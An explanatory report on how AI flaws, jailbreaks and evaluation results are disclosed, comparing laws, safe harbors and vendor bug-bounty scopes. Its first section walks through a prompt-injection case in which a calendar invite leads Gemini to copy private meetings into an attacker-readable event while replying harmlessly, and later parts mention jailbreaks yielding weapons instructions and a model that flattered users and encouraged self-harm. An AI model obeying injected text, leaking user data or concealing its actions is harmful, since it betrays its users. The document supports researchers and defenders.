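# Disclosing AI vulnerabilities and evaluation results across jurisdictions

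## What is disclosed about AI systems, by whom and through which channels

Disclosure means telling someone about a weakness or test result they did not know about. In computer security, the term has long covered both privately reporting a problem to the company that can fix it and later announcing it to everyone else. People who test AI systems adopted the term and most of the practices that go with it. Those practices only partly suit AI, and their legal force varies by country.

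### Three kinds of finding

A *flaw* is any condition or behavior of an AI system that breaks a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other harm. This definition follows *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a common form for reporting flaws. A flaw that someone can exploit to cause harm is also a *vulnerability*.

For example, The Hacker News described a weakness in Google's Gemini assistant in *Google Gemini Prompt Injection Flaw Exposed Private Calendar Data via Malicious Invites* (2026). Researchers at Miggo Security showed that an attacker could send someone a calendar invitation with instructions written into its description. The attack began only when the recipient asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings. Gemini read the invitation, followed the instructions, copied a summary of the person's private meetings into a new calendar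 event and gave a harmless reply. The attacker could read the new event in many company calendars. This technique is called prompt injection, in which a model treats text that should be data as a command. The details became public after the flaw was reported privately and fixed.

An *evaluation result* is a measured finding about what an AI system can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that R1, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks. Such a result doesn't call for a fix, but governments, customers and rivals may want to know it. Some results also reveal flaws. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a model that outside evaluators found, after its release, to flatter users excessively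 and encourage self-harm.

The remaining kind is a vulnerability that AI finds in ordinary software. For example, a language model might read the code of a mail server and find a buffer overflow, where overlong input spills into memory that the program needs for something else. The server's maintainers can repair this as they would any other programming error, but AI changes the supply of such discoveries. Melissa Hathaway argues that the most capable models now find exploitable vulnerabilities on their own, at a speed and scale that upset the old balance between discovery and repair, in an article whose abstract the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) reproduced in *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI*.

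### Who discloses

In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel sort AI testers by how closely they are tied to the developer. In-house teams have the closest ties, followed by researchers the developer hires, then people with no contract. Some testers fall between these groups.

Developers know most about their own systems and decide what to publish about them. Outside evaluators are organizations that test a developer's model or examine its practices. Many work under an agreement with the developer, which can give them deeper access but also limit what they may say. Independent researchers, including academics, security professionals and hobbyists, usually work with the publicly available product. Government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, test models on behalf of a state and may share results with other parts of government without ever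 publishing them.

A coordinator passes information between all these people. The best-known coordinator, the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for software since 1988. Its *CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) describes the work as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until nothing remains to be done and no one else needs to be told.

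Longpre and Appel write that many researchers don't report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer when a flaw affects several. Some have no obvious place to send a report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors, found that 36% had no reporting channel.

### What each channel makes public

| Channel | Who sees the finding first | What the public gets |
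|---|---|---|
| Private report (email, web form, bug bounty) | The developer | Nothing, unless the developer or the finder later publishes |
| Coordinator | The coordinator, then the affected parties it can identify | An advisory, normally after a delay |
| Vulnerability database | Anyone, once the entry appears | An identifier, the affected product and a short description |
| Preprint | Anyone | As much method and data as the authors include, without peer review |
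| Blog post | Anyone | Anything from a brief warning to a working attack |
| System card | Anyone, usually when a model comes out | The developer's own account of tests, risks and safeguards |
| Regulatory filing | A public authority | Whatever the law requires or allows the authority to release |

People often use several of these in sequence, as Miggo did. The private report is the least visible and usually goes no further than its recipient. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by developers, coordinators and databases. Nine allowed public disclosure, eight coordinated with other organizations and only three accepted anonymous reports. They found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same problem. Researchers therefore generally have to report a problem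 to each company separately.

Vulnerability databases help people confirm that they are discussing the same flaw. The CVE system, which the non-profit MITRE Corporation started in 1999, gives each publicly known software vulnerability its own identifier. The US National Vulnerability Database adds a standard product name, a category of weakness and a severity score. AI models do not fit this system well. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) identifies only two CVEs that MITRE recognized for machine learning systems, apart from the many for ordinary errors in the code libraries around them. In January 2026, a single article in The Hacker News listed four new identifiers for AI systems, so the practice is spreading, although a CVE for an AI product may not concern the model itself. Separate collections such as the AI Incident Database accept a wider range of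 reports, including *incidents*, which are events where harm or a breach of policy has already occurred.

### How coordinated disclosure arose

The debate over publishing security weaknesses is older than computers. Duo's *History of Vulnerability Disclosure* begins with a locksmith's 1853 treatise defending open discussion of whether locks worked. In software, the debate intensified in the early 1990s, when many system administrators found CERT's advisories too vague to act on. In November 1993, Scott Chasin founded Bugtraq, a mailing list where anyone could post a vulnerability without an intermediary cutting it down first. Goerzen and Coleman, in *From subversives to CEOs*, quote an early reader who was grateful to get the facts "without a bunch of legal noise".

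Supporters of this practice called it full disclosure, and they based their case on how vendors had behaved. In his 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, Schneier recalls that companies ignored private reports and sometimes threatened the people who sent them. When researchers announced a vulnerability without giving details, companies called it theoretical, then fixed it once the details were published. Schneier argues that users bear most of the damage from a vulnerability, so a vendor has little reason to pay for a fix until publicity harms the vendor too. Microsoft's behavior in the 1990s fits this account. In March 1997 the programmer Jeremy Allison released a tool that extracted scrambled passwords from Windows NT, and Microsoft replied that the problem was "not a security flaw". By 2002 Bill Gates was calling security the company's highest priority.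 Much of this history reflects the hackers' perspective, because Goerzen and Coleman relied on interviews with them as well as on archives for *Wearing Many Hats*, the longer report behind their article.

Opponents of publishing attack code also had evidence. In 2002 David Litchfield demonstrated attack code for a Microsoft database server at a conference. The Slammer worm later spread to about 75,000 victims within minutes, and Litchfield came to think its author might have used the code as a template. According to Duo, the episode led him to doubt the value of publishing sample code.

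Around 2000, a compromise emerged in which finders gave vendors a limited time to act before publishing a vulnerability. A hacker known as rain forest puppy circulated a policy that gave vendors five working days to answer a report, though they could take longer to fix the flaw. In October of that year, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish every vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed, though it could change the date if attacks were under way or a repair was unusually hard. It would not distribute attack code, because in its experience far fewer people benefited from such code than suffered from its misuse. It said it would not simply wait for vendors, because finders who saw no responsible way to publish would go public on their own to force a fix. Schneier accepted the compromise on the condition that full disclosure remained available as a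 threat.

Vendors called this "responsible" disclosure, which implied that anyone who published early was irresponsible. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) dropped the adjective, and CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* also rejects it as too vague. People who use the new name still disagree about when a finder may publish. Under Microsoft's definition, the finder gives the vendor an opportunity to offer a tested remedy before publishing details, unless attacks are already under way. It sets no date after which the finder may publish regardless. Most researchers now use the term to mean that they privately tell those who can fix the problem, then publish after an agreed or announced time. The length of that time is still disputed.

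### What ISO/IEC 29147 and 30111 ask of vendors

Two international standards set out procedures for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities. ISO/IEC's *Information technology – Security techniques – Vulnerability disclosure* (2020), the European adoption of standard 29147, covers a vendor's dealings with outsiders. It says the vendor should be able to receive, acknowledge and track reports, keep in touch with the reporter, and publish advisories that tell users what is affected and how to protect themselves. Its companion, ISO/IEC's *Information technology – Security techniques – Vulnerability handling processes* (2020), numbered 30111, covers the vendor's internal work of preparing a response team, verifying a report, developing and releasing a remedy, and following up.

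ISO/IEC 29147 requires a vendor's published policy to include only a preferred way to make contact. It recommends including scope, publication and recognition of finders, while a disclosure timeline and legal considerations are optional. A vendor can therefore follow the standard without committing to any date. Both standards address vendors, so neither binds the person who finds the problem. ISO and IEC registered a revision of 29147 in October 2025, as the entry for ISO/IEC's *Cybersecurity — Vulnerability disclosure processes* (2025) shows.

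### Where AI flaws differ from software bugs

According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, it is an open question whether AI needs its own disclosure rules. Several of the usual contrasts between AI and other software are differences of degree.

AI flaws differ most clearly from conventional software vulnerabilities because AI behavior is probabilistic. A buffer overflow is either in the code or not, but a model may refuse a dangerous request 99 times and comply on the hundredth, and everyone expects it to make some mistakes. Cattell and colleagues use the example of a spam filter. The vendor learns almost nothing from one missed message, and even thousands may require only a routine update of the training data, but an easy method for getting any message past the filter is worth reporting. Some other outputs are unacceptable even once. For cases between these extremes,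 vendors and reporters can disagree in good faith or bad. A vendor may dismiss a valid report by saying that the system is within its normal error rate, and outsiders cannot check. Longpre and Appel therefore want reports about a model's outputs to state how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts.

Repair is less certain too. A developer may have to retrain the model, change its design or narrow its purpose, rather than correct a faulty line of code. Even retraining may not remove the flaw. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) notes that many of the best-known AI vulnerabilities have no known fix, but that conventional security also has problems nobody can patch, which it manages by blocking particular attacks and making others harder to carry out. Online services add another difficulty, because developers change models without showing users a new version number. A finder whose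 attack stops working may then be unable to reproduce the original problem for anyone else.

*Transferable flaws* work on the systems of several developers. They also occur in ordinary software. When Dan Kaminsky found a weakness in the internet's naming system in 2008, he knew which vendors to involve. They met in secret and released patches on the same day, though the details leaked soon afterwards. With AI, the affected vendors can be harder to identify. CERT/CC once issued a notice about a weakness common to all classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. It could not say whom to notify, because the inventors of the method had not deployed the affected products and there was no practical way to tell which products used it. Responsibility for AI flaws may also be spread out. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes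 that several parties along the supply chain can each do something about a failure.

Open-weight models are the hardest to handle through a disclosure process that relies on the developer to fix the flaw. Their developers publish the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, for anyone to download. A company that hosts a closed model can change it for every user at once or withdraw it. OpenAI cannot do that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Developers can release a corrected version, but copies of the old one stay in use and products built on it have the same flaws. Developers also cannot see who is exploiting a flaw because, as the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains, they cannot monitor deployments or trace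 misuse to its source. Keeping a finding private while the developer prepares a fix gives less protection for these models, since the fix may never reach many of the people running them.

Many AI harms occur in ordinary use, without an attacker, such as when a model encourages self-harm or treats one group of people worse than another. The CVE program defines a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, so biased output seldom qualifies. The usual argument for delaying disclosure, that publication helps attackers, is much weaker in these cases, and users who learn of a bias can start protecting themselves immediately. The developer may still deserve time to check the claim, because a report of bias can be based on a skewed sample.

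### Norm, contract and statute

One of the three sources of duties to disclose, or to keep quiet, is a *norm*, a shared expectation about good conduct. Coordinated disclosure began as a norm, and CERT/CC states that it has no authority to prescribe how things should be done. Someone who breaks a norm risks their reputation and the cooperation of others, but no court will enforce it.

A *contract*, such as terms of service, bug bounty rules or a confidentiality agreement, binds those who agree to it. A researcher who breaches one can lose an account or be sued. Longpre and Appel warn that common bans on "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, if read broadly, can deter people from looking for flaws at all. A developer can address this concern with a *safe harbor*, a promise not to take legal action against testers who follow its rules.

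A *statute* is a law made by a legislature, and it applies whether or not anyone agreed to it. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires software manufacturers to operate coordinated disclosure, which is voluntary under ISO/IEC 29147. In principle, a statute applies only within the legislature's jurisdiction, while software crosses borders freely. In 2001 the FBI arrested the Russian programmer Dmitry Sklyarov at a conference in the United States, under American copyright law, over a program that decrypted Adobe's electronic books. His supporters protested that he had written it legally in Russia.

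## Checking that testing and reporting are lawful

Unlike Sklyarov, most people who test AI models don't risk arrest. They type prompts into a product they are allowed to use, and the most likely penalty is that the company closes their account. The legal risk grows when a test reaches other people's data or the servers that run the model, because anti-hacking laws, which differ by country, may then apply.

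### Four risks for a tester

| Risk | Who acts | Usual trigger | What the tester can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal charge | A prosecutor | Entering a computer, account or file without permission | Money, a clean record, sometimes liberty |
| Civil claim | The developer, or another company the test affects | Breaking the terms of service or causing damage | Damages and legal costs |
| Copyright claim | The owner of the copyright, or in serious cases a prosecutor | Bypassing a technical lock on protected work | Damages, sometimes a criminal penalty |
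| Loss of an account | The developer | Prompts that break the usage rules, whatever the motive | The model, and any research that depends on it |

The most likely penalty for researchers is losing an account, because a developer can ban them without going to court or proving harm. In his talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre says that researchers have lost access at many companies, and that some also fear hurting their chances of getting a job there. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) argue in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* that the implied threat of a ban is enough to discourage safety research. This evidence comes from people campaigning for change, but the US Copyright Office reached a similar view of what the obstacle is.

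### The United States

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed the access one has. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a license-plate database for money had not violated the act, because people exceed their access when they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not when they misuse information they were entitled to see. A subscriber who jailbreaks a chatbot from their own account has therefore probably broken a contract without committing a federal crime, although the Court left open whether a contract alone can put part of a computer off limits. Someone who tricks an AI assistant into revealing another customer's files faces much greater legal risk.

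In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring CFAA charges over "good faith" security research, according to CyberScoop. The department defines this as testing done solely to find or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to make that type of system safer. The policy guides federal prosecutors, so it doesn't stop states from prosecuting or companies from suing. It also fits some AI research poorly. For example, a tester who measures whether a model treats job applicants of different races equally isn't looking for a security flaw in the usual sense.

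Copyright law raised the same problem. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) generally forbids bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Copyright Office. In *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), the Hacking Policy Council (an industry group) and several academic researchers supported an exemption for good-faith research into the trustworthiness of AI, including matters beyond safety and security.

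The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. Shira Perlmutter, the head of the Copyright Office, had concluded that it would not help because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control of their platforms rather than from copyright law, according to Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Office Rejects Hacking Exemption for AI Bias Research*. Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* says the final rule was still useful because it clarified that common techniques for testing AI don't by themselves violate section 1201. A tester who breaks encryption to extract a model's weights could not rely on that clarification.

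In the next round, now under way, the U.S. Copyright Office said on October 28, 2026 that it intended to recommend renewing every existing exemption except one for repairing medical devices. Opponents had contested that exemption, and the office will now consider it afresh. The office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* includes the exemption for good-faith security research among the renewals sought. The office sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) requires supporters to submit their evidence by December 7, 2026 and opponents by February 22, 2027. The renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030, so this process could not produce an AI exemption before October 2027.

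### Britain's unfinished reform

The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* prohibits unauthorized access to computer material and contains no defense for research in the public interest. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised to add one for researchers who meet "certain safeguards". In May 2026 the government included the reform in a planned National Security Bill.

The planned defense would be narrow, according to unnamed people briefed on it and cited in The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. It would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a vulnerability, before confirming it was real. Only British nationals accredited by the UK Cyber Security Council would qualify, about 300 people in a workforce of nearly 70,000. They would have to do the testing themselves,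 and the plans did not address work done by AI agents. Sending adversarial prompts to a chatbot isn't scanning for exposed systems, so the defense would do little for most AI testers.

The Home Office told The Record that it was still refining the proposal. Ministers reportedly fear that a broad defense would give criminals legal cover. Critics answer that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules and none has reported trouble prosecuting criminals as a result. Disclose.io, which promotes legal protection for security researchers, reports in *Policy Pulse* (2026) that on July 14, 2026, the government again told the House of Lords that the defense belonged in the National Security Bill, which it had not yet published. Until Parliament passes a defense, a British tester who lacks permission must rely on prosecutors to decide that prosecution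 is not in the public interest.

### Why protection differs across the EU, and what Japan requires

EU law sets minimum standards for criminalizing attacks on computers, but member states write and enforce their own criminal codes. The NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, encourages but does not require governments to shield researchers from prosecution and civil liability. The Cyber Resilience Act imposes duties on manufacturers but doesn't give immunity to people who report vulnerabilities to them.

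Portugal added a protection for researchers to its cybercrime law in 2025, through Decree-Law 125/2025. Computer Weekly's *CYBERUK ’26* (2026) describes the conditions. Researchers may act without the owner's permission only to find vulnerabilities, which they must report immediately. They may not install malware or flood a system with traffic. They must respect the integrity of any data they reach and delete it within ten days after the owner fixes the problem.

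Belgium's law of April 26, 2024, also protects researchers who lack the owner's permission. They must act without intent to defraud or harm, and do no more than is necessary to establish the vulnerability. They must send a first notice to the organization and the national cybersecurity center within 24 hours of the discovery, and a full report within 72 hours. They also need the center's consent to publish. Other countries are still deciding whether to offer such protection. Latvia's defense ministry, for example, consulted on a safe harbor for researchers until August 28, 2026, according to *Policy Pulse*.

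The Portuguese and Belgian laws concern vulnerabilities, so they are most useful to someone investigating prompt injection or leaked data. They apply less clearly to a study of biased answers. Such a study seldom requires accessing a system without permission, however, so the tester may not need the protection.

Japan's Act on Prohibition of Unauthorized Computer Access (1999) forbids using someone else's login credentials over a network, or entering information or commands that get around a system's credential check. Violations carry up to three years in prison. Under that wording, a jailbreak typed into the tester's own account seems to fall outside the offense, because a model's refusal to answer isn't a check on who is asking. Logging in as someone else would be an offense even for research, since the Act has no general exception for researchers. It does exempt access that the system's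 administrator has approved.

### What a contractual safe harbor promises

Permission matters under most of these laws, so a company that grants it can reduce a tester's criminal risk as well as its own power to sue. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) found that no major developer of foundation models offered comprehensive protection to outside testers.

In 2024, Longpre and other researchers proposed a voluntary safe harbor for AI. Its legal part was a promise by companies not to sue over good-faith research that followed their disclosure rules, and its technical part was a promise not to suspend accounts because of that research. The technical part addressed the penalty testers were most likely to face. An open letter supported by ARVA, a non-profit concerned with AI vulnerabilities, asked companies for similar protection and fairer access. By 2025, some of the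 same researchers wanted more than voluntary commitments. A paper by 34 authors, summarized by Johnson, policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, recommended requiring providers to offer safe harbors.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other organizations, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. Organizations that adopt these standard terms agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, which can include probing a model's behavior, its unintended outputs and ways around its safety measures. HackerOne's older safe harbor covered conventional security research. The new one covers AI research left out by definitions that mention only security flaws.

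Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* reports that an organization that adopts the safe harbor also promises not to take legal action and grants "limited exemptions" from restrictive terms of service. The exemption removes one reason for the company to close a tester's account. The tester should still ask beforehand whether the company's automated enforcement accounts for the exemption, since a filter that detects dangerous prompts can't identify who has permission to send them.

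Under another clause, the adopting organization agrees to support a researcher if a third party brings a claim against them over authorized work. The organization can't waive the third party's rights, and the safe harbor applies only to AI systems that the organization owns or controls. For example, a shop that builds a customer-service bot on another company's model can authorize tests of its bot, but it can't authorize an attack on the model provider's other systems or promise that the provider will keep the tester's account open.

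Whether a promise protects a tester can depend on who judges good faith. HackerOne's *Safe Harbor* recommends that the organization not decide this alone. The organization and the tester should try to agree and, if they can't, look to accepted practice. It also recommends that a later disagreement not remove protection that already applies. HackerOne turns on its conventional safe harbor by default for new programs, but organizations must choose to add the AI version. Neither changes a program's scope, so testers still have to check that the program lists the system they want to test.

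Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) gives the company much more control. Anthropic promises not to sue over research that follows the policy, but reserves "sole discretion" to judge whether a researcher acted in good faith. The policy covers conventional weaknesses in its websites and applications, and excludes adversarial testing of its models. Anthropic welcomes reports of jailbreaks at a separate address, but that invitation gives researchers less protection than a promise not to sue over the testing itself, so someone planning a large jailbreak study should ask for written permission first.

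### The July 2026 guidance

On July 15, 2026, cybersecurity agencies from the United States, the UK and the Netherlands, and Japan's coordination center JPCERT/CC, issued joint advice to software makers and online services. CISA's *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) recommends a public disclosure policy open to anyone, the widest possible scope for testing, and a safe harbor. It also advises against blanket confidentiality agreements.

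Under the sample clause, if a researcher makes a good-faith effort to follow the policy, the supplier will "consider your research to be authorized", help resolve the issue and neither recommend nor pursue legal action. If someone else takes the researcher to court, the supplier will make the authorization known. This is useful evidence for the defense, but the supplier does not promise to pay for a lawyer.

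AI companies that copy the guidance should adapt it. It lists repeatedly accessing a system as an example of what a policy may prohibit. That suits an ordinary break-in, where one successful entry shows that the vulnerability exists, but a tester measuring how often a model gives a dangerous answer may have to prompt it hundreds of times.

The guidance isn't binding. As *Policy Pulse* points out, it changes neither the CFAA nor the Computer Misuse Act, and a researcher could still face prosecution under either. But it gives researchers something official to show a company that has no policy or responds to reports with threats.

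### Ten state AI bills

American states have begun to regulate the developers of the most capable models. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. The bills require large developers to assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They don't create offenses or liability for researchers, but they also contain no safe harbor for those who use a frontier model in authorized security work.

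Disclose.io worries that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks gives developers another reason to refuse any request that looks like hacking, even from someone with permission to test the system concerned. A Michigan bill, and an Illinois bill that has not advanced, cover attacks "conducted by or assisted by" a model. California's law and several others are narrower and concern a model acting without meaningful human oversight, though an AI agent running an authorized scan might fit that description too.

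The most obvious objection is that these laws concern disasters. The California group's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which no authorized test would approach. Disclose.io accepts this reading but argues that companies comply by restricting any capability that could in theory lead to such a disaster. It presents this as an inference, and developers were already refusing hacking requests before legislators drafted the bills. Disclose.io considers Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack the best model because it covers only access that is unauthorized or exceeds authorization. That definition still doesn't oblige a developer to serve an authorized tester.

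### Why developers restrict testing

Developers have good reasons for some restrictions. A tester's jailbreak may be identical to a criminal's, and a company that exempts everyone who claims to be a researcher will also exempt criminals who lie about it. Tests can also expose customers' data or slow a service for other people. Anthropic's conditions address these dangers by forbidding testers to disrupt its systems, keep data or exploit a vulnerability further than is needed to prove it exists. Anthropic also asks researchers to wait for written notice before publishing. It says it supports their right to publish eventually and that the timing matters for preventing harm.

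Researchers object less to these precautions than to the company's power to apply them as it likes. A developer that can ban its critics has a conflict of interest when it decides which of them acted in good faith. Special access programs don't remove this conflict, since the company chooses who joins. Longpre says this leaves some groups of researchers underrepresented, and that people outside elite institutions are more afraid of breaking the rules. Agreed standards for good faith, and appeals heard by someone other than the developer, would address the objection without letting every anonymous user ignore the rules.

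### A case that crosses three countries

Suppose a researcher in London tests a model that runs on servers in Portugal and belongs to a company in California. She pays for her own account and sends prompts designed to get around the model's safety training. The company can close that account wherever she lives. It could also sue for breach of contract, probably in the court named in its terms. If she does nothing else, criminal charges are unlikely in any of the three countries.

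Then one of her prompts makes the model reveal a file belonging to another customer. British law can apply because she acted from Britain, and Portuguese law because the servers are in Portugal. US law can cover computers abroad when their use affects American commerce or communications. The Justice Department's policy may help her in the United States. The Portuguese exemption may help in Portugal if she reports immediately and meets its other conditions, but neither the policy nor the exemption is a defense in a British court.

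A safe harbor from the Californian company helps in all three places because it is evidence that the company permitted the test. But if another business owns the Portuguese servers, the Californian company can authorize tests of its own model there but not an attack on the host's systems. Anthropic's policy, for example, excludes systems that its service providers own or control. It also excludes people who live in countries under US sanctions, so a colleague living in one of them could do the same work and have no protection.

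She should stop once she has enough to prove the leak, avoid opening more files and report it to the company without keeping the customer's data. If she wants to find out whether the host's servers caused the leak, she needs the host's permission as well. Ideally, before starting, she would have obtained the Californian company's written permission, naming the model, the account and the methods she planned to use.

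## Classifying a finding and choosing whom to tell

The researcher in London now has two findings to report. The leaked file is a conventional security vulnerability, which most companies with a reporting channel will accept. The prompt that got around the model's safety training is a jailbreak, and some companies that pay well for reports of leaks will refuse it or direct her to a feedback button. She should report the two separately, so that the company doesn't reject the leak along with the jailbreak.

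### Sorting the finding

The FLARE-AI reporting form starts with three yes/no questions that are useful whatever channel the reporter chooses. One is whether the flaw has already harmed people, their rights, property or infrastructure. If so, it has caused an incident, which should be reported to both the developer and an incident database. Another is whether someone with bad intent could use the flaw. If so, it is a vulnerability, and publishing it immediately could help attackers. If the answer to both is no, the flaw is what safety engineers call a hazard, a condition that may still lead to harm.

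The remaining question is whether the report involves sexual abuse material depicting children, real or synthetic. Merely possessing such material can be a crime, so a researcher who attaches it as evidence may commit an offense. FLARE-AI shows the reporter which authorities to contact instead of forwarding the report. Among the 12 existing systems that Longpre and colleagues compared, only the AI Incident Database had similar guidance.

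The reporter must also work out which company is responsible for the flaw. If a shop's customer-service bot runs on another company's model, a jailbreak may be the model provider's problem, while a leaked order history is probably the shop's. Outsiders often can't tell which model a product uses. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* recommends that application companies either forward reports to their model provider or name the provider so that researchers can report to it directly. Until companies do this, it is safest to tell both the application company and the model provider.

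### What 264 vendors accept

For that study, Piao, Li and Woods selected 264 companies from the market research firm Gartner's product lists for nine categories of AI. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms, through search engines and in security.txt, a standard file where websites list their security contacts. They found no channel at 96 companies, the 36% mentioned earlier. About 40% of the 264 paid for reports, 16% accepted them without paying, and 21 companies offered only an address or similar contact.

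Only 48 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, which is 18% of the whole sample, or 29% of the 168 companies with a channel. The study's figures for particular flaws have much smaller denominators because they are based only on the policies that mention the flaw.

| Flaw | Policies that mention it | Policies that accept it | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model extraction (stealing a model or copying its behavior) | 10 | 9 | 90% |
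| Prompt injection | 14 | 10 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Jailbreak | 11 | 3 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false output presented as fact) | 7 | 1 | 14% |

The three companies that accepted jailbreaks are therefore about 1% of the sample. The other 253 companies, whose policies don't mention jailbreaks, haven't necessarily refused them. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, had no AI terms in its policy but still patched a prompt injection that let attackers run code. The study also excludes private programs, whose rules aren't public. It covers policies up to August 2025, before Google and OpenAI opened their current AI programs.

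Companies were most willing to accept a flaw when their policies described its effect. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorized access to data accepted reports of it, as did all eight that mentioned unauthorized actions. A reporter can therefore lead with the result, such as "this email makes the assistant forward a user's contracts", and explain the prompt injection afterwards.

Some of the reasons companies give for refusing reports of AI flaws are better than others. Eight companies excluded flaws with no demonstrated security impact, and five excluded flaws that nobody could reliably reproduce. A better report can sometimes overcome these objections. Seven said the model was behaving as expected, which a reporter can't answer with more evidence because the company has decided what behavior it will tolerate. Two said they could not patch the flaw directly.

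These exclusions cover much of what the public complains about. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the reported incidents involving companies in the sample, but only 5% of the companies accepted reports about such content. News coverage probably exaggerates the gap, since journalists notice an offensive chatbot more easily than a stolen model.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accept

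On March 25, 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities. It covers harmful actions by AI agents, exposure of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways to bypass its account controls. When an attacker uses text to hijack another person's agent, including to steal data, the attack must work at least 50% of the time to qualify. The announcement gives no such threshold for other findings.

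General jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and that it can fix through specific steps. According to SecurityWeek, the top reward is $7,500 for severe, consistently reproducible problems reported with suggested remedies. OpenAI's separate bounty for conventional security flaws pays up to $172,000 for exceptional findings (Pogorelec, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, 2026).

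OpenAI has a private program for jailbreaks that get a model to help with dangerous biology. It pays up to $50,000 for a *universal jailbreak*, one that works consistently across many harmful requests, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Doubles Bounty Reward To $50,000 In Safety Push*. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA).

Anthropic's public security bounty policy lists an email address for reporting jailbreaks without payment, but Anthropic has several other reporting routes. Anyone can submit a universal jailbreak concerning biological threats through the form on Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) page. To be paid for one, a researcher must join the program described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which offers up to $35,000. Participants must apply and sign an NDA that bars them from disclosing a jailbreak without Anthropic's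 consent, even after it is resolved.

The rules for reporting jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks are looser than those of the biology program. After a reported jailbreak led the US government to suspend access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model in June 2026, Anthropic opened an unpaid program for jailbreaks that get cyberattack help from that model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that the program requires no NDA, lets researchers publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and leaves them free to tell other developers. They think outside pressure explains the difference, since the biological risks are at least as serious.

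Google's AI bounty, which opened in October 2025, pays up to $30,000 for flaws such as theft of sensitive data and "rogue actions", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. Its exclusions include jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek. Google asks people to report jailbreaks through its products' feedback tools. Prompt injection is a common way to cause a rogue action, however, so anyone reporting one should show what the injected text made the product do.

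Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried those tools. One was a thumbs-down button with a few labels, which gave no acknowledgment, and the other was a form for reporting illegal content, which warned that Google might take no action. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak worked. SpaceXAI gives an email address for reporting model flaws. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

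Google defends its exclusion by arguing that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and may be impossible to eliminate. That argument is reasonable when the jailbreak produces an insult or something a search engine would find, but not when it produces weapons instructions, which put people outside the session at risk. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that repairs must be slow, since some methods let developers block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both have a stake in outside testing, because Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers.

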